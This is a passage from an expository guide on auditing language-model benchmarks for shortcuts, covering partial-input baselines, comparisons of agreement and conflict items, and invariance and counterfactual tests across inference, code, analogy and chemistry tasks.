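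These numbers are much less impressive than they look, because a model that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time on a top-10% task. Jablonka's baseline instead guesses "yes" and "no" at random in the proportions found in the training data, which should make it right about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The bibliographic model for frameworks retains 79% of the chemical model's advantage when measured from 82%, but only 4% when measured from 90%. For solar cells, neither model does better than always answering "no", so their equal accuracy is no evidence that either can pick out a good cell.

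Accuracy also hides large differences between models on such tasks. In a set of 1,000 materials, 100 of which belong to the top 10%, a model that flags three materials and is right about two has an accuracy of 90.1%. A model that flags 119 and is right about 60 has the same accuracy, although it finds 30 times as many of the top materials. For a rare category, the auditor should report the share of true cases the model finds and the share of its positive answers that are correct, and should include "always no" among the baselines.

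Jablonka acknowledges the problem in the caption to the heat-stability results, warning that the effect is smaller, or absent, under a different metric or when the model predicts the decomposition temperature itself. The result for predicting whether a framework survives the removal of its solvent is less striking but more robust. The bibliographic model's accuracy was only 0.655, below the chemical model's, but it beat the simple baseline on every metric that Jablonka tried. The five tasks suggest that bibliographic details often carry some of the signal, but they provide only weak evidence that these details carry nearly all of it.

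Both studies use only conventional models built from decision trees, so their findings concern the datasets, not language models. A language model may be able to use authorship more directly, because the names of well-known frameworks, such as UiO-66 and MIL-101, include an abbreviation of the laboratory. A model given the name also receives that clue, but neither study shows whether any language model uses it. Both studies let work by the same authors appear in training and test data, and a later section covers splits that prevent this.

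### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Partial-input tests of language became common in 2018 through work on natural language inference, where a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, withheld the premise, which should make the task impossible. A simple text classifier still got 67% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

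Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their model did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. On one dataset, it also outscored the best published system, which was given both sentences.

The clues came from how people wrote the items. Workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind. They often contradicted the premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or claiming that someone was sleeping. They wrote hypotheses that followed from it by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example in the workers' instructions made the same substitution.

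Benchmark items written by language models can have the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 items were apparently easier to guess, from many of the same clues.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, applied the idea to general-purpose language models without training them on the task. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects at college level) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). They had twelve models answer each question normally and then from the options alone. In the prompt for the second version, they explained that the question was missing and told the model to use any strategy necessary.

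All 12 models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives about 25%. Letting the models reason before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was absent. For GPT-5 Mini, a higher reasoning setting produced much longer traces but only slightly higher accuracy without the question.

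On ARC and MMLU, models did far better with the question than without it, so the options alone cannot explain their scores. The most worrying result was on Super GPQA, the hardest benchmark, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with or without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their normal scores in that setting are therefore no evidence that they used the question. When they reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably.

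These figures depend on the prompt. When Balepur and colleagues switched to a standard prompt from an evaluation library, the options-only score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ARC fell from 48% to 41%. They tentatively attribute such drops to models declining to answer more often. A model may therefore score low on a prompted partial-input test because it declined to answer, even if the input contains usable clues.

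In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in tests of image understanding. They asked four leading models questions about pictures without showing them the pictures, and the models usually answered as though they could see them. On six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. When the researchers told the models that the picture was missing and asked them to guess, performance fell markedly.

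The 70% to 80% figure is a ratio of the two accuracies that doesn't correct for guessing, so it overstates what the text alone contributes. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% with images and 40% without them has a ratio of 80%, but it keeps only 60% of its above-chance score. The text still contributes a great deal. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. It outscored every leading image model on the held-out test questions and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

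Training a predictor on shortened items, as in that last experiment, measures how much information the clues contain, while prompting a finished model measures how much of that information the model can already use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did both on MMLU-Pro, where ten options per question make chance accuracy 10%. Given only the options, the language model Qwen3-4B scored 23% when they prompted it and 41% after they trained it to pick the right answer.

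A benchmark that passes the prompted version of the test can still fail the trained one. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, an older benchmark on which models could often find the answer without the question. Prompted models did worse on the subset, as intended. But Chandak and colleagues found that a trained model reached 93% on it from the options alone, compared with 87% on the original. Benchmark designers checking whether items contain clues should therefore train a model to answer from the options alone. The prompted test is better suited to auditing one finished model.

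### When the options give away the question

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model can get a high score from the options alone by legitimate means, so they reject the usual view that such a score is a sign of something wrong with the benchmark or the model. In one trace they print, a model that saw only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. This takes some of the knowledge that a school science test is supposed to measure.

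To see how common such strategies were, one of the researchers sorted 180 ARC traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model by the methods they contained. A second researcher checked 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement. Some traces relied on shallow cues. For instance, when asked to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question.

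When a model guessed what the question was and then answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered wrongly, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Traces that used shallow cues were significantly more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

The contrast between 83% and 9% is partly expected, because a model that guesses the right question will usually get the right answer. It is still good evidence that models sometimes succeed by reconstructing the question, provided that the traces describe what the models did. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as "soft evidence" after three checks. In one of these, another model could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time.

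A model might also reconstruct a question from its options because it memorized the benchmark during training. Balepur and colleagues found no reconstruction that matched the original word for word, but they say they can't rule out leakage.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used reconstruction as a sign of memorisation. They gave 12 models the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked for the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus recovered 26.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the weakest model recovered 9.3%. Better models recovered more, which could be because they had memorised more or because they were better at inference. Nananukul and Kejriwal accept that the rate can't distinguish these explanations. Testing models on questions written after their training would help to do so.

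The item-by-item results are more informative. Each model answered 56% to 71% of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them, and this was the largest group for every model. Each model both reconstructed and correctly answered another 7% to 25%. Even if all of those answers came from memory, most of the correct answers would need another explanation.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models the question without the options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Shortcut use doesn't account for the whole 31-point drop, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising one, and some questions don't have a single correct answer until the options narrow them down. Chandak and colleagues filtered out such questions in their own work. The drop still means that a multiple-choice score is a poor estimate of how often a model could produce the answer unaided.

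The reply from Balepur and colleagues affects how an audit explains a proxy's score more than how it measures it. If the engine stands out because it doesn't belong in a kitchen, the item is faulty and better options would fix it. The item may be fine if a well-informed reader could infer the question from four sensible options. But inferring a question is a different ability from answering one, and a benchmark that reports only the final score doesn't distinguish the two.

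### What the result allows an auditor to conclude

A low score for the proxy does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset that hid half of a code in the premise and the other half in the hypothesis. Neither half reveals the answer, so a model given only one of the sentences scores at chance, but a model given both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

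They then found a milder case in real data. A model given only the SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The noun solved 15% of the items that had seemed free of clues. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". People in the training data smile at cameras, so the model correctly answered "contradiction". This is a shortcut rather than inference, but a hypothesis-only test could not have detected it. A failed proxy-only baseline therefore rules out only the specific proxy tested, in the form in which it was tested.

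A high score for the proxy shows that a model *could* get that score from the proxy, but it doesn't show that any given model *does*. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the difference directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI hypotheses alone, and another on premises and hypotheses together. The first scored 70% and the second 91%. From these scores alone, the second model could have been answering most items from the hypothesis and using the premise only for the rest.

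To find out, they chose items that a simple model, usually one that wasn't given the premise, had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted this by having her walk the ox in a green field. The new premise had her sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before, which was now wrong.

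The model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. It had learned to use the premise even though its training data contained many clues that made the premise unnecessary. Those clues still affected it, however. The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, but accuracy was 42% on items where the answer changed from "neither" to "follows".

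This was a single, fairly small model on one kind of task, and other models may behave differently. That possibility supports the same caution, because the partial-input score was a property of the data and would have been just as high however the full model worked. A general-purpose model that never trained on the benchmark has had less opportunity to learn the clues, so the gap between what it could do and what it does is likely to be wider. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 18 points lower on the MMLU-Pro options before training than after it.

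The same reasoning applies to smell. If the overlap in molecules alone matched the human distances as well as the best language models did, the auditor could say that those models had not shown any ability beyond counting shared molecules. The auditor would need conflict items to show that a particular model actually counts them.

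## Comparing items where proxy and target agree with items where they conflict

To find out whether a particular model relies on a proxy, an auditor can sort the test items into agreement items and conflict items and score each group separately. The overall score is a weighted average of the two results:

overall accuracy = q × (accuracy on agreement items) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on conflict items)

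Let q be the share of agreement items, those where the proxy and target give the same answer. In a hypothetical test with q = 0.8, Model A gets every agreement item right and every conflict item wrong, so it scores 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%. Model B gets 80% of each group right and also scores 80%. The proxy predicts all of Model A's answers, but Model B is equally accurate whether or not the proxy agrees with the target.

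Because no model can score more than 100% on the agreement items, the formula also implies that accuracy on the conflict items must be at least (overall accuracy − q) / (1 − q). With q = 0.8, a model that scores 95% overall must get at least 75% of the conflict items right, while a model that scores 80% might get none. An auditor who knows q can thus rule out a pure proxy strategy from a high enough overall score, even if nobody has published separate scores for the two groups.

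### Word overlap in inference and paraphrase

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, made this comparison for natural language inference. They suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. That rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis stays the same, the rule still predicts entailment, which is wrong.

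In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, q is 89%. Among the training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. MNLI has 392,702 training examples in total, so a model that always followed the rule would get fewer than one in a thousand wrong because of it.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS in which q is one half. Its 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, cover three versions of the rule. In the broadest, the hypothesis may use the premise's words in any order. In the others, it must be an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost perfect on the agreement items but mostly scored below 10% on the conflict items, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the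 training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, so the failure came largely from what they had learned from MNLI.

Researchers still use HANS in this way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the conflict items for the broadest rule, it scored only 9.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A training method meant to discourage shortcuts raised that score to 54.3%, with a spread of about 19 points across three training runs, and lowered MNLI accuracy by less than a point. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models, which are larger than BERT, on a small part of MNLI. Its training method improved their HANS scores mainly on the conflict items, so those models had been making avoidable errors there too. Because both studies trained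 their models on MNLI first, their results are limited evidence about a general-purpose model that receives the question in a prompt.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in most cases, language models drew inferences from metaphors more accurately in the original sentence pairs than in paraphrased versions that shared less wording. This alone doesn't show that the models relied on word overlap. Relying on overlap would help a model when the hypothesis follows from the premise and hurt it when it doesn't, so an auditor has to split the results by correct answer. The paper also measured overlap by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That number tends to grow with sentence length, and the models did worse on longer sentences, so an apparent effect of overlap could partly be an effect of length.

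*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the classic test for paraphrase. It has 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some are paraphrases and others are not, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The best models of the time scored below 40% after training on existing datasets, which contained few such non-paraphrases. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised their scores to 85%.

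### Separating a proxy from a fixed preference

HANS leaves one ambiguity. The right answer is "follows" on every agreement item and "does not follow" on every conflict item, so a model that always said "follows" would also score 100% and 0%. The high MNLI scores of the models that McCoy and colleagues tested rule this out, since always saying "follows" would be right only about a third of the time there. A better test includes both right answers with the proxy present and with it absent. The auditor can then fit a regression to the model's answers:

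share of "yes" answers = a + b × P + c × T

P is 1 when the proxy points to "yes" and 0 when it points to "no", and T is coded the same way for the target property. The regression predicts whether the model answers "yes", with intercept a and coefficients b on P and c on T. A model that almost always gives the same answer has b and c near zero and a close to 0 or 1. A model that follows only the proxy has b near 1 and c near zero, while a model that judges the target property correctly has c near 1 and b near zero. The more often P and T agree, the less precisely the regression can estimate b and c separately.

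Computer code is a good example because two programs can look almost identical but behave differently. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two Python programs always produce the same output. For the look-alike pairs, they took two copies of a program and applied up to five small edits. A harmless edit might change "a < b" to "not (a ≥ b)", and a harmful one might change it to "a ≥ b". They kept harmful edits only if the changed program failed at least one test. They also included different solutions to the same programming problem and solutions to unrelated problems.

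The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model called equivalent. These percentages are calculated from the accuracies in the paper, counting every wrong answer as the opposite answer. The last two columns show b and c in percentage points, with the four groups weighted equally.

| Model | Look alike, behave alike | Look alike, behave differently | Look different, behave alike | Look different, behave differently | Effect of looks (b) | Effect of behaviour (c) |
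|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, reasoning first | 92.3 | 83.3 | 85.2 | 10.5 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 | 45 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 19.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 22 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5 | 7.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 | 21 | 69 |

DeepSeek-Coder answered "equivalent" to nearly everything. It was right on 99.5% of the look-alike pairs that behaved alike and 0% of those that didn't, which on its own would suggest a proxy strategy of judging programs by their looks, but it also called 97.5% of the unrelated pairs equivalent. When Oza and colleagues asked it to reason first, this fixed preference largely disappeared and the model began to depend on looks. It then rejected most of the unrelated pairs but still accepted 83% of the look-alikes that behaved differently.

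GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, rarely accepted similar-looking programs that solve different problems. Most of the effect of appearance on its answers comes from the opposite error, rejecting different-looking programs that solve the same problem. Some of those rejections may be right, because Oza and colleagues left the problem description out of the prompt, and two correct solutions can behave differently on inputs that the problem rules out.

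*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied that opposite error directly. Li and colleagues used a compiler to produce very different-looking versions of the same program in CUDA, a language for graphics processors. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on equivalent pairs to how different the programs look. However, their inequivalent CUDA pairs came from unrelated programs, which presumably look different too, so P barely varies. A general tendency to answer "no" to CUDA questions would give the same result.

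A smaller experiment in the same study fits the proxy explanation better. The model, o3-mini, had correctly judged two matrix-multiplication programs equivalent. The researchers then made two variants of one program, each missing a different line that made parallel threads wait for each other. Each removal introduced a bug but barely changed how the program looked, and o3-mini still answered "equivalent" both times. It corrected itself when the researchers hinted that such lines were missing. Two variants of one program are only an illustration of how the model can miss a change in behaviour when the code looks similar.

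### Stories that share a plot but not a topic

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished surface similarity from relational similarity in her 1983 theory of analogy. Two stories have surface similarity if they share characters, objects or settings, and relational similarity if their events are connected in the same way. An analogy depends on relational similarity. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the base story is about hardship at work that ends in a reward. One candidate is also set at work but ends in rejection. The other follows a couple through a breakup to a happy ending, so it is the better analogy despite the different topic.

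Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, turned this distinction into a test with 1,096 items. They started from short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. Each item gives a base story and two candidates, one of which is analogous. Either candidate can resemble the base story on the surface or not, which makes four groups. Guessing scores 50% in all of them:

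| Analogous story | Other story | Sentence-similarity baseline | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar surface | Different surface | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Similar surface | Similar surface | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Different surface | Different surface | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| Different surface | Similar surface | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

The first row contains agreement items and the last contains conflict items. The third row, where neither candidate resembled the base story, helps explain GPT-4's failure on the conflict items. GPT-4 did little better than guessing in that row, so it often missed the analogy. Its accuracy fell far below guessing when the wrong candidate resembled the base story. Difficulty alone can reduce a model to guessing, but accuracy falls well below that only if something draws the model towards the wrong answer.

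The baseline picks the candidate whose text is closer to the base story according to a small language model. It scores 1% on conflict items partly because Sourati and colleagues used the same model to select analogous stories as far as possible from the base. The groups also differ in who wrote the right answer. People wrote the analogous stories with a different surface, while GPT-3.5 drafted those with a similar surface and the researchers edited them. A model might have recognised the machine-drafted story by its style, which would raise its accuracy in the first two rows.

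Conflict items alone would also be a poor test because, as Sourati and colleagues point out, a model could do well on them by always choosing the less similar story. The best score on their conflict items, 74.6%, came from UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model that scored only 60.7% on the agreement items. The researchers credit the model with greater robustness to distracting similarities, but a partial preference for the less similar story would produce the same pattern.

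Khojasteh and colleagues broke the same stories down into lists of events and tested newer models on them. They report accuracy separately for items where the analogous story has a similar surface and items where it doesn't. Qwen3-8B scored 52% on both when it answered directly. When asked to reason step by step, it scored 79% on the items with similar surfaces and 42% on the others. The two groups are the same size, so its overall accuracy rose from 52% to about 60%. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that reasoning had improved the model's grasp of analogy, although it had become worse at finding analogous stories that differ on the surface.

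In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models a base story from this collection and asked them to score 20 candidates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored an analogous story above a non-analogous one about 89% of the time, while two small Llama models were close to guessing. The candidates included all four types, but the 89% covers all comparisons together. If a quarter of these were conflict items, the two leading models got at least (0.89 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 56% of them right, even if all their errors were on those items. That would be well above GPT-4's 29%, but surface similarity could still account for most of their errors.

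### Worked examples that mislead through shared wording

A proxy can also come from how a question relates to the rest of the prompt. Users often include a solved problem to show a model how to approach a new one. Similarly worded problems can often be solved by the same method, so shared wording is a proxy for a shared method. A conflict item is a question that is worded like the solved problem but needs a different method.

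Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five models trained to reason at length. For each question, they searched about 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and added them to the prompt with high-quality reasoning. Every model became less accurate. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, adding one solved problem lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one solved problem and 4% to 8% with three.

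In one example from Wang and colleagues, seats must be chosen from a row of 16 so that nobody has someone on both sides, which rules out three occupied seats in a row. The solved problem in the prompt had a stricter rule against neighbouring pairs, and the model applied that rule to the new question. They class this as a failure to transfer a method, but it is also a clear conflict item, since the prompt's rule leads to a wrong answer.

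Wang and colleagues' main example of misleading wording is weaker. The question asks about numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, apparently by copying a similar step from the solved problem. This conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11, and the difference must be even because the digits add up to 36. If it weren't 0, it would be at least 22, and four of the digits would have to add up to at least 29, but the largest possible sum is 26. The model may well have copied the step, but its error was to ignore the other requirement, that the last digit be even.

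We can't tell from the overall losses how much of the harm comes from wording, because every solved problem was chosen for its similarity to the question, and long prompts may disrupt these models whatever they contain. An auditor could separate the two effects by comparing similar solved problems with unrelated ones of the same length, and with ones that use the right method in different words. Wang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by removing the solved problems after the model had reasoned but before it answered. They also had models write down how a solved problem differed from the new one, and what carried over, before solving the new one. GPT-4.1 then scored 48% on the AIME, compared with 34% when it answered directly, so the solved problems contained useful information.

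### When conflict items are harder, mislabelled or few

A gap between the two groups has other possible explanations, which an auditor should check before blaming a proxy.

Conflict items may simply be harder than agreement items, and the best check is to give both to people. On HANS, 95 online workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers scored 75% on items where the right answer was "follows" and 77% on items where it was not, while the models fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Three linguists averaged 97%, so it is also unlikely that the items were unfair. For the stories, people scored 7 points lower on conflict items than on agreement items, and GPT-4 scored 65 points lower. Difficulty for people might explain 7 points of GPT-4's drop, but it is unlikely to explain the other 58.

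People and models may find different things hard, so the auditor should also match the items. The simplest way is to build each agreement item and its conflict counterpart from the same material, as Oza and colleagues did by making harmless and harmful edits to the same kinds of program. If the items already exist, the auditor can pair them by length, vocabulary and how many people answered them correctly, and drop any without a match. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical pattern, so that a model wouldn't fail because a construction was new to it.

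Filtering items by difficulty can also distort the comparison. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked which of two stories has a plot more similar to that of a third. They kept only items on which two language models had disagreed. Because each item has two options, exactly one of those models is right each time, so their scores on the final test would add up to 100% however good they were. GPT-4o-mini scored 67% on this test and a simple word-overlap rule scored 56%, but language models had generally done very well in pilot work without the filter. Low scores on such a test therefore reflect performance on the hardest items rather than on the task as a whole.

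A small share of wrong answer labels can make a model seem to rely on a proxy it never used. Suppose a two-answer test has 900 agreement items and 100 conflict items, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The errors turn 45 agreement items into apparent conflict items and 5 conflict items into apparent agreement items. The apparent conflict group then has 140 items, 45 of them with wrong labels. A model that answered every item correctly would score 99% on the apparent agreement group but only 68% on the apparent conflict group.

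Labelling errors matter most when conflict items are rare, because many mislabelled items from the large agreement group then end up in the small conflict group. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that at most 89% of their labels are correct. An auditor who splits such a test should recheck every conflict item by hand. Code benchmarks can also be mislabelled. Oza and colleagues note that BigCloneBench, a collection of program pairs labelled as doing the same job or not, includes pairs wrongly labelled as equivalent. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) found that most combinations of model and prompt did badly on BigCloneBench pairs that are labelled equivalent but look different, so some of these apparent misses may be correct answers. The labels for harmful edits in Oza and colleagues' own benchmark are much more reliable, because a failed test proves that the two programs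 behave differently.

Conflict items are also often few, which makes the measured accuracy on them imprecise. Suppose a model gets 12 of 20 conflict items right, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 39% to 81%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 39% to 78%. On a two-answer test, the model could be guessing or could be fairly good. If it also got 64 of 80 agreement items right, the gap between the groups would be 20 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 43. The auditor would need roughly 92 conflict items to narrow the interval for their accuracy to about 10 points either way.

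Fewer items are enough when the result is extreme. If the model got none of the 20 right, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be only 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With more answer options, getting every item wrong is weaker evidence against guessing. The smell benchmark has nine "Strongly Similar" pairs that share no molecules, and a model guessing among the four categories would miss all nine about 7.5% of the time.

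Repeating the same items does not make up for having few of them. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) ran each of 18 story problems 100 times. This gives a precise estimate of how a model handles those 18 stories, but the sample size for a claim about stories in general is still 18. Items built from the same template are not independent either. HANS has 15,000 conflict items but only 15 templates for them, and BERT's results varied widely between templates. It scored 39% when the premise joined two people with "and", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. An auditor should therefore calculate the interval from the variation between templates, because treating all 15,000 items as independent would make it far too narrow.

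## Changing the input: what should alter the answer and what should not

A benchmark often contains too few conflict items to score separately, but an auditor can make more by altering existing items. In an *invariance test*, the auditor changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the names of the people in an arithmetic problem, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. In a *counterfactual test*, the auditor changes something that should affect the answer, such as one of the numbers, and checks whether the model gives the new correct answer.

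A model has to pass both invariance and counterfactual tests. A model that ignores the evidence passes every invariance test, because changes to the evidence can't affect its answer. In a counterfactual test, the auditor has to check that the new answer is correct, because a model that reacts to every change will also give a different answer.

A chemistry task in *From Answers to States* (2026) combines changes that should alter the answer with changes that should not. The model decides whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. In 157 of the 300 pairs, the second string is the same molecule written differently, and in the other 143 it is a chemically altered molecule. A model that judged every pair to be the same would get all 157 rewrites right and score 52% overall. The benchmark combines both kinds of pair into one score, so an auditor should score them separately.

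*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), by Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, established small edits that change the right answer as a standard tool in language research. Experts edited test items from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The researchers also measured how often a model got every item in a set right, a stricter measure than accuracy. If each set has two items with opposite answers, a model that gives both the same answer has 50% accuracy but gets no set fully right.

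### Replacing the evidence

*MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a counterfactual test built around the measurements chemists use to identify molecules. The model receives part of a molecule, two to four candidates for the whole molecule, and one measurement, and has to work out which candidate the measurement came from. In one item, the visible part is a ring of three carbon atoms with an amide group attached, and the missing piece could be an acetyl, hydroxyl, nitrile or second amide group.

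There are 136 items and 394 candidates. The data cover infrared, Raman and ultraviolet–visible spectra, the dipole moment (how unevenly electric charge is spread over the molecule), an energy gap between electron orbitals, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which reflects the surroundings of individual hydrogen or carbon atoms. NMR data come in six formats, making 11 kinds of input. All the values come from quantum-chemical calculations, not laboratory measurements. Xie and colleagues dropped items whose candidates had nearly identical data, so the evidence should distinguish the candidates in the remaining items.

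Each item has four versions:

| Version | Measurement the model receives | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | None | Original molecule |
| Original | From the original molecule | Original molecule |
| Shuffled | From a molecule in another item | Original molecule |
| Replaced | From another candidate in the same item | That other candidate |

The version with the measurement removed is a partial-input test. The seven models scored between 33% and 43% on it, compared with 38% for random guessing, so they could find few clues in the candidates alone.

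Xie and colleagues calculate three scores from the other versions. *Reliance Margin* is the accuracy with the original measurement minus the accuracy with a shuffled one. *Counterfactual Flip Rate* covers only the items that the model got right with the original measurement. It is the share of replacements after which the model switches to the candidate that the new measurement came from, averaged first within each item and then across items. The main score, *Property-Grounded Recovery*, gives equal weight to the original and the replacements. For one item it is

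Property-Grounded Recovery = 50 × (S + R / (n − 1))

S is 1 if the model is right with the original measurement and 0 if it is wrong, n is the number of candidates, and R is the number of replacements for which the model picks the right candidate. The benchmark averages this score over all items.

Suppose an item has candidates A, B and C, and the original molecule is A. The model picks A when given A's measurement, B when given B's, and A again when given C's. It is right on the original and on one of the two replacements, so its score is 50 × (1 + 0.5) = 75. Its flip rate is 50%.

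Although the paper does not mention it, an average clearly above 50 under this formula means that the model used the measurement. A model that ignored the measurement and always picked A would score 50 × (1 + 0) = 50, and one that always picked B would score 50 × (0 + 0.5) = 25. Even a model that could identify every original molecule from the structures alone would therefore average no more than 50.

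The table gives this score for five of the inputs, with NMR data as plain lists of peaks:

| Model | Infrared | Ultraviolet–visible | Dipole | Hydrogen NMR | Carbon NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.4 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
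| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 58.2 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 37.7 |
| ChemDFM 14B | 38.9 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 35.6 |
| Random guessing | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.7 |

Six of the seven models clearly used the infrared spectrum. The exception is ChemDFM, a model trained specifically for chemistry. When its first answer was right and the infrared spectrum was then replaced, it switched to the newly correct candidate only 10.5% of the time. A model that guessed again each time would do so about 40% of the time, so ChemDFM seems mostly to have repeated its first answer, a habit that would score very well on an invariance test.

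One item shows why a right answer to a single version is not enough. Models had to choose between an ester, which was the original molecule, and an ether. They were given carbon NMR data from the ester in one version and from the ether in the other. Astra chose correctly both times. Sol and Opus chose the ether both times, so they were right only on the version with the replacement data. Luna was wrong both times.

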